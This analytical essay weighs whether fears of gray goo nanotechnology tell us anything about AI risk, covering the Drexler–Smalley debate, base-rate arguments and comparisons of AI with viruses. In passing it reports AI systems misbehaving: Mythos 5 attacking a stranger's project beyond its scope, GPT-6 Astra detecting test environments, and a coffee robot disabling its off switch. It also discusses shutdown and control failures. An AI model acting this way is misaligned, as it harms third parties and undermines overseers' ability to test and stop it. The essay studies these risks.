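The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Its central idea was the assembler, a microscopic device that would build things by putting reactive molecules exactly where its program specified. Drexler expected assemblers to make almost anything cheaply and to help cure most diseases. But they could also build more assemblers. If some escaped and could live on what they found outdoors, they might crowd out living things, as introduced species sometimes do. Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that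 would spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He added that people already had trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies.

Runaway nanotechnology became known as the gray goo problem, although the machines wouldn't have to be gray or gooey. Drexler explained that the name emphasizes that something could wipe out life and still be less interesting than crabgrass. Like a virus, gray goo would have no desires or plan.

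Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much larger audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He grouped nanotechnology with engineered organisms and intelligent robots because all three could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control." Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, where a runaway program could at worst disable a machine or a network, but he thought runaway replicators in the physical world could destroy the biosphere.

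Joy had read Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that the breakthrough needed to build assemblers would probably come within 20 years. That was a big leap, since a molecule that works as a switch is far simpler than a machine that can build a copy of itself.

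Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of other nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the living world. Joy feared that the shield might attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought the only realistic alternative was to give up certain kinds of research. As a precedent, he pointed out that the United States had abandoned biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same.

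### Three hours or 20 months

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked out how fast gray goo could spread. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. He estimated that the simplest machine able to digest living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself.

One such machine would weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and about 23 percent of that is carbon, enough for roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. Getting from one machine to that total takes about 109 doublings, which at 100 seconds each is about three hours. The calculation is the same as for an epidemic with an R of 2, except that a generation lasts 100 seconds instead of three days.

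Heat would prevent self-replicating machines from quickly consuming all living matter. Freitas expected the machines to give off about 100 million joules for every kilogram they built, and at full speed they would burn up the living matter they were feeding on. To keep global warming to about 4°C, which he thought climate monitoring would detect immediately, they would have to spread their work over about 20 months. He believed this would give people plenty of time to respond.

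In another, more worrying scenario from Freitas, machines floating in the air would take carbon from the atmosphere and run on sunlight. By his figures, they would reach 1 percent of the density needed to block the sun after 1.85 days, and the full density after two days. If people noticed them only at 1 percent, they would have about three and a half hours to act. Better dust monitors might give an earlier warning, but his cleanup plan relied on a fleet of defensive nanomachines that somebody would have to build in advance.

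Freitas thought all of this was unlikely to happen by accident. A machine that could live on natural materials would be very hard to design, so he expected it to appear only after a long, deliberate effort or from experiments aimed at creating artificial life.

### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought that nobody could build an assembler. He credited Drexler's book with getting him started in nanotechnology, but in a 2001 article he argued that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they were holding.

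Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He compared assemblers to enzymes, which carry out precise chemistry in cells without gripping atoms one by one. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the resulting exchange of letters.

Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could make the kinds of things living bodies make, but not steel or a silicon crystal. If Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry that didn't need water, Smalley wanted to know what it was, because chemists had failed to find it for centuries.

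Drexler then described a factory that would fit on a desk. Inside it, conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley didn't believe this would work. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, just as you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together.

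Smalley had identified a real difficulty. A replicator that needs water has many of the weaknesses of living things, while a dry one needs chemistry that nobody had demonstrated. But he showed only that Drexler hadn't explained how to build a dry assembler, not that nobody ever could. The New Atlantis (2004) sided with Drexler, writing that no one had sustained a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology.

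Smalley also complained to Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children." He had recently read 30 essays by students in the Houston area. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the students were deeply worried about them.

### Drexler changes the design

In 2003, remarks by Prince Charles led to what Physics World called "banner headlines" about nanorobots turning the planet into gray goo. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a joint report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for urgent research on a more ordinary problem. Too little was known about how nanoparticles (very small particles) affected health and the environment. The report also recommended rules to control people's exposure to them.

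In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. As Drexler explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), the paper argues that manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that don't copy themselves, so nobody has a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require.

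Drexler's desktop factory could still make parts for another factory, so production could grow exponentially. But it could no more move around on its own than a desktop printer can. According to University of Toronto Magazine, Phoenix and Drexler also pointed out that engineers could leave out the ability to use natural resources or to mutate. Without people to supply it, such a factory could make no copies of itself, so its R would be zero.

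Their paper also argued that natural chemicals are too varied for one machine to feed on everything, since a dandelion and a lion have very different chemistry. This is a reason to doubt that gray goo could eat the whole living world, but a replicator with a narrower diet could still do enormous damage. Freitas had thought the greatest near-term risk might come from a simple machine that ate only tire rubber and asphalt and could spread along the world's roads.

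The paper's press release was titled *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), but Drexler still held that no physical law forbids runaway replication. He called the gray goo scenario an "obsolete distraction" because he thought the chief danger was what people might deliberately do with powerful nanotechnology. He also regretted the catchy name, and wrote that fewer people would have noticed the problem if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication."

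### Why nobody has built one

*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* reports that in 1986 Drexler expected assemblers within 30 years. Joy's 20-year timeline ended in 2020. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2025. Looking back at that prediction in *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones described Drexler's vision as "largely unrealised."

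Other kinds of nanotechnology have done better. Chemists have built molecular motors, researchers can design tiny structures made of DNA, and some COVID vaccines use very small particles to carry genetic instructions into cells. None of these is an assembler. Jones points out that these technologies copy the way biology works, whereas Drexler wanted to apply mechanical engineering to molecules.

One possible explanation is that Drexler's machines don't work. In 2005, Jones listed six practical problems that researchers would have to solve, and he has seen little progress on them since. He also suspects that basing the design on ordinary machinery was a deeper mistake. At the scale of a cell, surfaces stick together strongly, water behaves like thick syrup, and randomly moving molecules jostle everything. These conditions hinder machinery of that kind, but living cells make use of them, for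 example through parts that assemble themselves.

Slow progress doesn't prove that something is impossible, though. Jones himself accepts that living cells prove that sophisticated molecular machinery can exist.

Another possible explanation, based on an argument by Phoenix and Drexler, is that nobody wanted a free-living replicator. Manufacturers plausibly never would. But nobody has had a desktop nanofactory, so nobody has been able to build gray goo and decided against it. Phoenix and Drexler's argument is mainly a reason to expect manufacturers to behave safely in the future. It doesn't cover terrorists, who were one of Joy's worries.

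A third possibility is that the field never really got started. In 2003, Drexler complained that people falsely believed molecular manufacturing was impossible, and that this was holding back American research. He said the work needed a coordinated engineering program, not a collection of separate science projects. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* discusses why the military didn't pay for such a program. It casts doubt on its author's earlier view that credible fears in 2001 of al-Qaeda working on nanotechnology would probably have been enough to make it happen.

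Jones isn't convinced that politics stopped the field. He points out that the argument took place mostly in the United States, and that proving a Nobel laureate like Smalley wrong is a good way to advance a career. If the technology were easy, he would expect someone in China to have built it by now. This is a strong reply to anyone who blames Smalley, but a weaker one to the claim that no government has funded a program on the scale Drexler thought necessary.

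The warnings may also have helped prevent runaway nanotechnology, though there is little sign that they did so in the way Joy intended. Governments didn't adopt his proposal to give up the research, and no laboratory is known to have abandoned a nearly finished replicator out of fear. But the fear may have slowed research indirectly. Drexler thought that scientists who wanted to separate their own work from gray goo began to deny that his original ideas were possible, and that this hindered research.

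Difficult engineering seems to be the best-supported explanation, because it would have slowed researchers in every country, whatever they wanted or feared. A lack of money probably made the engineering problems harder to solve. Neither explanation applies easily to AI, since companies already sell AI agents and spend enormous sums on improving them. If warnings about nanotechnology did prevent a disaster, that would be a reason to listen to warnings about AI.

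### Is AI the next nanotechnology?

In *Techno-pipe dreams*, an essay for Aeon, the science writer Philip Ball observes that Joy's fears sound remarkably like the fears some technology leaders now express about AI. In the late 1990s, people expected nanotechnology to bring either utopia or disaster, while AI "didn't seem to be getting very far." The essay's subtitle is a warning not to be tricked again by Silicon Valley's magical thinking.

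The failure of predictions about runaway nanotechnology is some reason to doubt similar predictions about AI. Some of the same people promoted both technologies, and someone whose confident prediction has failed deserves less trust the next time. The reasoning is also similar. Like people who warn about AI, Joy expected a series of small, sensible advances to end in a sudden breakthrough that people couldn't undo.

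But Kurzweil's predictions show how unreliable this comparison can be. In 2005 he predicted advanced nanotechnology by about 2025 and superhuman AI by 2029. Jones notes that nanotechnology then made little progress toward what Kurzweil had described, while AI has undoubtedly made a huge amount. Someone who dismissed technologies in 2000 because of disappointing results would have dismissed AI too, and been badly wrong about what it could do.

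Others who compare the two technologies draw different lessons. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* says it doesn't predict that AI will fail. *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, published in The Conversation, focuses more on how to develop a new technology responsibly, and expresses doubt that people working on AI are applying the lessons of nanotechnology.

In *Apocalyptomania*, a response to a 2017 warning about AI from Elon Musk, the philosopher Don Howard argued more broadly that people are terrible at predicting how technology will change their lives, though he didn't discuss nanotechnology. A 1937 report for President Roosevelt, for example, failed to anticipate nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics, jet aircraft and computers, even though scientists already had the basis for nearly all of them.

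These are good reasons to distrust anyone who gives an exact date for superintelligence. But in all of Howard's examples, forecasters failed to foresee powerful technologies that did arrive, which is the opposite of what happened with gray goo.

Howard also predicted that AI would remain specialized because that was what customers wanted. At the time, companies were building separate systems for driving, translation and medical diagnosis, and he wrote that no one was trying to build a universal AI. Companies now sell general-purpose models. His failed prediction supports his view of forecasting, but it undermines his reason for not worrying about AI.

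He made a stronger argument against people who treat extinction as infinitely bad. If it is, then any chance of it outweighs any benefit, and since every invention carries some tiny chance of an unimagined disaster, we could never invent anything. But someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent doesn't have to treat extinction as infinitely bad to take the risk seriously. A 5 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

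Howard worried that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from problems such as autonomous weapons and surveillance. Drexler made nearly the same complaint about gray goo, but he also had a specific reason to worry less about it. Manufacturers could get everything they wanted without building a replicator. The nearest equivalent for AI would be something like Bengio's goal-free predictor, but companies and their customers want agents.

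The failure of nanotechnology does count directly against stories in which a superintelligence kills everyone with "diamondoid bacteria," self-copying machines made of diamond-like carbon. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* notes that Émile Torres, a critic of the movement that worries most about AI risk, cites the phrase as a reason to dismiss that risk. If such machines can't work, no AI could use them, but an AI system could do harm in other ways. Mythos 5 needed only email and a code-sharing site to target a stranger's project.

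### What does a clean record prove?

The skeptic argues that people have feared many new technologies and none has destroyed civilization, so the next one probably won't either. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula, the rule of succession, for this kind of reasoning.

Suppose that every feared technology has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, but we don't know what *p* is. Before looking at any cases, we treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance that *n* technologies in a row cause no catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We use this to give more weight to the values of *p* that fit the record better, and then take the average:

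∫₀¹ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

This is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with a catastrophe and one without. After ten feared technologies without a catastrophe, the chance that the next one causes one is 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. Hardly anyone would board a plane with that chance of crashing, so the figure isn't very comforting.

The chance is higher if some of the ten technologies never existed. A lack of recorded side effects doesn't show that a drug is safe if nobody has taken it. Similarly, self-copying nanomachines have never run out of control because nobody has built them. If people built only three of the ten technologies, the record contains three trials, and the chance for the next one is 1 in 5.

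A skeptic can reply that gray goo is still relevant evidence, because a technology that never arrives can't hurt anyone. We can account for this by estimating separately the chance that a technology gets built and the chance that it causes a catastrophe once it exists. If people built three of the ten technologies, the rule puts the chance that they will build the next one at (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 1 in 3. We multiply that by the 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe once it exists, which gives an overall chance of 1 in 15. For a technology that already exists, the chance is still 1 in 5.

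AI falls between these cases. AI agents exist, but an AI that could overpower humanity doesn't, and a skeptic may reasonably doubt that anyone will build it. Nanotechnology is one example of an expected breakthrough that didn't come. But the progress of AI itself is much better evidence about whether a more powerful AI is coming.

None of these fractions is a serious estimate of the danger from AI. With no evidence at all, the rule gives a catastrophe a 1 in 2 chance, which is a strange place to start. Suppose we start from 1 in 100 instead, and are as open to changing our minds as if we had already seen 98 more safe cases than Laplace's rule assumes. The formula then becomes 1/(*n* + 100):

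| Technologies built without a catastrophe | Chance for the next one, starting from 1 in 2 | Chance for the next one, starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 103 |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 110 |
| 100 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 200 |

Someone who starts by estimating the risk at 1 in 100 barely changes that estimate after ten safe technologies. They may be right that the risk is low, but most of their confidence doesn't come from that record.

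The answer also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used for the estimate. Skeptics choose feared technologies. A pessimist could choose species that people introduced to a new continent, such as rabbits in Australia. Joy quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who chose encounters between species. When a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials. We can't use the arithmetic to determine which of these classes AI belongs to.

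Understanding how a disaster would happen can be far more useful than counting past cases. Before the first atomic test in 1945, a calculation by the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. With no earlier atomic explosions to count, the rule of succession would have given a 1 in 2 chance of disaster. According to Joy, a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and Teller later ruled it out. Nobody has a comparable calculation of the risk from AI.

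### Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is a better example for skeptics than nanotechnology, because people feared it and then developed it. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus could escape from a lab and spread cancer.

In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone the most worrying experiments. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how the work could continue. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, with riskier work requiring more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the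 following years as biologists learned more.

The epidemic that people had feared from genetic engineering never came, and the technology became very useful. Bacteria with a human gene now make insulin for people with diabetes, and Joy reported that by 2000 more than half of the world's soybeans contained genes from other forms of life.

Recombinant DNA counts as a real trial, but its inventors paused and then worked under strict rules. The experiments may have been safe all along, which would explain why nothing terrible happened when the rules were loosened. Or the early precautions may have prevented accidents while biologists found out which experiments were dangerous. Laboratory precautions can fail, as when smallpox escaped in Birmingham three years after the Asilomar meeting.

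The scientists at Asilomar paused their riskiest work until they had agreed on how to contain it, and what they feared didn't happen. Their success would be an odd reason to take fewer precautions with AI. The comparison would be more reassuring if AI developers paused their riskiest work in the same way.

### The missing witnesses

A record of past technologies cannot include one that killed everybody, because nobody would be left to write it. Joy quoted a passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many planets whose inhabitants discover science. Some set limits on its use and survive, while others perish.

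Suppose there are 1,000 such planets, and each develops ten dangerous technologies. If each technology has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, about 904 planets will survive all ten. If the chance is 20 percent, only about 107 will. Historians on every surviving planet will find the same record of ten feared technologies and no extinctions, so they can't tell from the record alone whether the chance was 1 percent or 20 percent.

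Philosophers disagree about how far this undermines the skeptic's argument. Survivors are more than eight times as common when the risk is 1 percent as when it is 20 percent, so some say our survival is still evidence of a low risk. Others reply that we could only have observed our own survival, so we shouldn't infer anything from it.

The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave survivors, because people would be around to notice them. If a technology that could cause extinction would probably cause lesser disasters first, the absence of those disasters would be reassuring. Gray goo has never caused even a small disaster, but we can learn very little from that because nobody has built the machines. AI systems exist and have already caused smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

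## Where does the comparison with viruses and nanomachines break down?

Viruses, self-copying nanomachines and AI systems could all get out of control without feeling anything, but they differ in many other ways. Some differences make AI look more dangerous than a virus, and others make it look safer.

| | Virus | Gray goo nanomachine | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Yes | No | Yes, but none that could overpower humanity |
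| Who copies it? | Infected cells | It would copy itself | Mostly people |
| How does it get past obstacles? | Selection over generations | Selection, if its copies varied | Planning, within a single task |
| What can it harm? | Its hosts | Whatever it could digest | Whatever people connect it to |
| What does it need? | Living cells | Raw materials and energy | Computers, power and maintenance |
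| Can people change it after release? | No | Probably not | Yes, if they control the copy |
| Who gains by spreading it? | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone | The companies that sell it |

### An opponent that can plan

A virus can't prepare for a vaccine and can get past one only through blind selection, which takes generations. Mythos 5, by contrast, changed its methods several times within a single run.

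*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how an AI agent can adapt this quickly. The agent assesses the situation, acts, observes the result and reassesses. Its weights can stay the same throughout, because the new information is in the text it is working from. A virus can adapt only through changes in its genes. But errors can build up over the many steps of an agent's plan, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an agent with permission to act won't necessarily act well.

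One advantage of blind selection over planning is that it requires no understanding. An infected person can carry billions of copies of a virus, so a resistant one may turn up even if no scientist could have designed it. An AI system that relies on planning may never get past an obstacle it misunderstands.

People can also give an AI system instructions, which they can't do with a virus. An explicit prohibition usually stopped Mythos 5. Testers can put an AI system in a fake company to see how it behaves, although this works less well if the system realizes the company is fake, as GPT-6 Astra often did.

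AI can also do harm in more ways than a virus can. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, the risk researcher David Manheim compares their "attack surfaces," the points at which each can do damage. Pathogens attack bodies, which have evolved defenses over eons and which scientists have studied intensively. AI could also do damage through computer networks, infrastructure, markets and politics, few of which are known to be robust.

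One reader objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim answered that other hosts have had a long time to adapt too. That is generally true, but evolved defenses may not help much against something new, such as calicivirus when it first reached Australia's rabbits.

The people who install an AI system partly control how much of this attack surface it can reach, through permissions that nobody can set for a virus like smallpox. If they let the system read a database but not change it, it can't directly corrupt the data. It might still do harm through someone who trusts its advice, so Sienicki and Sienicki recommend examining the model, tools, permissions and people together.

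AI companies also profit by getting their systems into as many workplaces as possible, whereas hardly anyone has had a reason to spread a human disease, and self-copying nanomachines would have had few buyers. According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, Drexler and Phoenix argued that governments could and should prohibit any dangerous self-replicating design. Banning a design that no manufacturer wants is much easier than banning AI systems that businesses already rely on.

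But an AI product also has a maker, so customers can sue the company or take their business elsewhere, and the company can withdraw a faulty model. These remedies help only when people notice the harm and can trace it to the product.

### Pulling the plug

The most obvious reassuring difference is that AI runs on machines that people own. SE Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, points out that today's AI depends on humans for huge amounts of electricity, hardware and maintenance. People can turn off an AI system they are unhappy with. On this view, we should start to worry when an AI can get its own power, spare parts and guarded warehouse, which is nowhere close to happening.

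According to SE Gyges, AI systems do exist that somebody forgot to turn off or wasn't watching. The remedy is to make people pay attention, as we already do at airlines, banks and power plants.

This is a real difference, since smallpox could not be switched off and eradicating it took a worldwide vaccination campaign. But the argument works best for the largest models in the largest data centers, and less well for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Open-weight models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that since January 2026 the best of these have been about four months behind the best closed models on average. In hacking ability, the gap is six or seven months.

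Smaller models need much less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests.

A downloaded model hasn't escaped, because it does nothing until somebody runs it. But the person who can shut it off may be a criminal or just careless, and other people may not know where the computer is.

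SE Gyges also expects AI to make computers safer. An AI system that can find a flaw in a program can help fix it, and far more people and money go into fixing flaws than into exploiting them. That may well be right in the long run, but a published fix can help attackers before it protects users, whereas a virus cannot make use of a published vaccine recipe. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could study security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

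### When switching off costs too much

People may also hesitate to use a working off switch. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system, yet find it very hard to stop for lack of a workable alternative.

Suppose a hospital group sees a sign that its AI system may be causing serious harm. If the system is causing that harm, leaving it on will cost $100 million. Shutting it down will cost $1 million in canceled appointments, so a shutdown is worthwhile whenever the chance of serious harm is above 1 percent.

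Suppose that a few years later, the group no longer employs anyone who can do the work by hand, and a shutdown costs $20 million. Shutting down is then worthwhile only if the chance of a real problem is above 20 percent. Before, the group would have switched off the system over a warning sign that is right 10 percent of the time. Now it leaves the system running, even though the system hasn't resisted. The coffee robot disabled its switch because a shutdown would have interfered too much with its task, and here people leave the switch alone for much the same reason.

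An outage in November 2026 gives some idea of how disruptive switching off widely used software could be. Hanna and Muldowney report in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that when Microsoft's Office software failed, 430 million workers in 70 countries couldn't work for a day. Nobody had to decide whether to switch the software off in this case, but anyone facing that decision would think hard about it first.

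Organizations can make shutdowns less disruptive by maintaining independent backups, keeping staff who know how to do the work, and practicing. A defender of SE Gyges could add that people would accept a day of chaos in a real emergency. They probably would if the emergency was obvious, but the hospital has only a warning sign that is usually a false alarm.

Switching off a system also doesn't undo what it has already done. If the maintainer had accepted Mythos 5's malicious code, the code would have stayed in the project after the model stopped running. In this respect, switching off a system is like quarantining the first patient, which helps a great deal before anyone else is infected but much less afterward.

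### Retraining and evolutionary history

Developers can retrain an AI system that behaves badly, which nobody can do with a virus in the wild. SE Gyges thinks training has largely succeeded in making AI systems follow instructions. On this view, the systems that broke into important things had been told to hack, but hacked the wrong targets. Gyges expects smarter systems to make fewer such mistakes because they will be better at working out what people want.

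The low attack rates of newer Claude models fit this view, unless those models were just better at recognizing tests. Mythos 5 fits it badly, because it kept attacking even when it could describe the attack as out of scope.

Retraining is also limited because a developer can change only the copies it controls. If someone has downloaded a model with a dangerous flaw, releasing a corrected version doesn't fix their copy. That person can also retrain the model, perhaps to remove whatever caution the developer put in.

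AI systems lack the long evolutionary past of a pathogen. This is also reassuring, but only up to a point, because they learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about breaking into computers and persuading people.

A new attacker can do a lot of damage if the defenses are also new. Our immune systems are very old, but the internet has existed for only a few decades. The Morris worm had no ancestors, but the computers it attacked had never faced anything like it.

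### Would gray goo have needed AI?

Some people argue that gray goo would have needed AI. To turn the planet into copies of itself, a machine would have to find raw materials, identify the elements in them, extract and refine those elements, and make and assemble parts. When it ran out of one element, it would have to find more or redesign itself, all while people were trying to destroy it. A machine that couldn't think would soon get stuck, and anyone could then scrap it. On this view, the fear of gray goo was a less plausible form of the fear of misaligned AI.

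If this is right, gray goo isn't an example of a mindless danger. Its absence over the past forty years would also be weaker evidence for skeptics, because the AI it needed didn't exist for most of that time.

But a replicator doesn't have to consume everything to cause a disaster, and COVID-19 caused enormous harm without doing so. Freitas's airborne machines would have needed only sunlight and the carbon in the air, which are available almost everywhere. A human designer could also plan in advance, by programming the machines to hide in dark corners and send some copies far away before anyone noticed them. Ordinary computer viruses work like this, with the programmer finding a flaw and the virus repeatedly exploiting it in one fixed way.

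Another version of the argument is that gray goo would eventually become intelligent. Small copying errors would create variation for natural selection to act on, and evolution has produced intelligence before. But engineers could make these errors extremely rare. Each machine could carry three copies of its instructions and build nothing unless all three agree. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error, the chance of errors in all three is one in a billion, and the errors would also have to be identical to go unnoticed. Living things have no check this strict. A well-designed replicator could therefore spread without evolving, as the Morris worm did.

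A weaker claim, which is easier to defend, is that something mindless could cause a catastrophe but might need intelligence to kill everyone while people fought back. Even that isn't certain, because a fast enough replicator might leave people no time to fight back.

### Catastrophe without a single agent

An AI catastrophe could happen without any one system planning it, for example if humans do the planning. Stuxnet, a computer program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, carried out an attack that people had spent years planning. A far more capable AI system could do far more damage in the same role, even if it couldn't plan or understand its situation.

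If a person used an AI system to cause a catastrophe, that would be misuse, so it wouldn't settle whether a machine needs desires to be dangerous. But the system would need only one of Carlsmith's three properties, advanced capabilities, because the person would supply the planning and strategic awareness. Such a catastrophe might therefore be possible sooner than one caused by an AI agent.

The person and the AI system together can fairly be described as having all three properties, so an agent is still responsible, but it matters which of them does the planning. If the person does, police can arrest them and intercept messages between conspirators, and one person can direct only so many systems at once.

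In other scenarios, nobody plans the harm. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which humanity dies out as a result of AI, with no single person, organization or AI system as the cause. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how separate harms, such as disinformation and growing concentration of wealth and power, could worsen each other until they added up to a catastrophe.

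Something similar can happen among organizations. The developer of an AI system might assume that customers will monitor the system, the customers might assume that a regulator has approved it, and the regulator might assume that the developer has tested it. Each assumption is understandable, but together they leave nobody checking the system.

Relying on the same AI model can make essential services much more likely to fail together, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose that ten services each fail on one day in 100, for an average of 0.1 failures a day. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 1 in 10²⁰. If they all rely on the same AI model and fail only when it does, the average is still 0.1 failures a day, but all ten fail together on one day in 100. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that adding up average losses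 gives the right total but doesn't show how likely the worst losses are to occur together.

Viruses are a closer comparison for these scenarios than for the coffee robot, because an epidemic is also a disaster that nobody plans. A virus spreads through hospitals because of how people work and travel, not because it tries to, and an AI failure could likewise spread because of how organizations depend on each other.

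A skeptic can reply that these are failures of human institutions, and that outages, propaganda and market panics happen without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki largely accept this. They say anyone making the argument has to show how AI changes the likelihood, speed or scale of such events. They also insist that severe disruption is very different from extinction, and that each step from one to the other needs its own evidence.

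Nobody has supplied that evidence for the whole sequence. These scenarios suggest that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without having even a functional goal that conflicts with ours. But they are more speculative than the worry about agents that pursue a task too far, since AISI has observed an agent doing so in a way that affected a real person.

### Rules made for germs

Manheim was mainly concerned about policy. He thought comparing AI to biological risks misleads people about how prepared we are. When a doctor finds a case of a dangerous disease, rules specify whom to tell and what happens next. Laboratories have safety standards, and decades of work have made accidents much rarer. When he wrote, AI had no agreed list of incidents to report, no body to receive the reports, and no standards for developing risky new systems.

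The European Union's AI Act was new at the time, and governments and companies have done more since, so the contrast is less stark now. But Manheim also noticed a difference in incentives that new rules won't remove. Scientists who work with pathogens generally accept precautions because they may be the first to catch a deadly virus if they are careless. Carelessness with an AI agent doesn't make an engineer ill, so if a government copied laboratory rules for AI companies, engineers wouldn't have this motive to follow them.

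One commenter doubted that biology is as well understood as Manheim implied. The commenter wrote that if you asked an immunologist whether a new vaccine would make the body attack itself, they would tell you to run laboratory tests and then trials. Manheim replied that immunologists may not know the answer but do know which experiments would provide it, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it. That slightly understates what AI testing can do, since tests have found dangerous behavior before release. Still, a bad result is much stronger evidence that a system is dangerous than a good result is that it is safe.

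Another commenter, Steve, thought it made no sense to ask whether the similarities or the differences were more compelling overall. His heart and David Manheim's work in very similar ways, for example, but the two men probably have quite different tastes in films. Whether a difference matters depends on what someone is using the comparison to show.

For example, someone might argue that governments may neglect AI even after a frightening incident, because they neglected pandemics even after COVID-19. Pointing out that AI has a different attack surface from a virus would not rebut this argument, because it is about how governments behave.

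Manheim didn't mind people saying that AI is progressing exponentially and that COVID-19 showed the need to act early, but he objected to the general claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens. Fast growth is enough to support the lesson about acting early, but the claim about regulation depends on details of pathogens that AI may not share.

### Smallpox or yeast?

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, made the broader complaint that people often mistake comparisons for evidence, though he doesn't object to using them to explain an unfamiliar idea. One example was the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison of training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that might tear your face off when it grows up. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a friendly young creature can become dangerous, but not that AI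 is likely to. He also listed Carlsmith's comparison of AI to an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it is out.

Like a virus, baker's yeast copies itself, evolves and has no mind, but people have used it to make bread for thousands of years. Anyone who uses smallpox to suggest that AI will probably be a disaster needs to explain why AI is more like smallpox than like yeast. Barnett thinks an honest estimate has to start from all the relevant cases, including those that weaken the argument.

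In the comments, Chris Leong replied that giving up comparisons would be a mistake because most people need something concrete to think about. He suggested offering two and explaining where AI falls between them. Smallpox and yeast would make a good pair. Manheim also defended comparisons, though he had criticized the one with biology. Barnett had presented his own picture of the future as a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, and Manheim called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps."

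Harmless microbes such as yeast don't weaken Davies's argument, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that nothing without a mind can be dangerous. The rabbit virus that escaped from Wardang Island is a counterexample, however little AI resembles a virus.

Estimating the danger from AI is harder, because we would have to correct for every difference from a virus: planning, the larger attack surface, commercial demand, the off switch, retraining and the lack of an evolutionary history. Suppose each of these six corrections could lower or raise the estimate by up to a factor of three, and we can't tell which. Since 3⁶ is 729, AI could be anywhere from 729 times less dangerous than a virus to 729 times more. A skeptic who starts from gray goo has the same problem. Studying AI systems directly could narrow that range, but learning more about viruses or nanomachines would hardly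 help.
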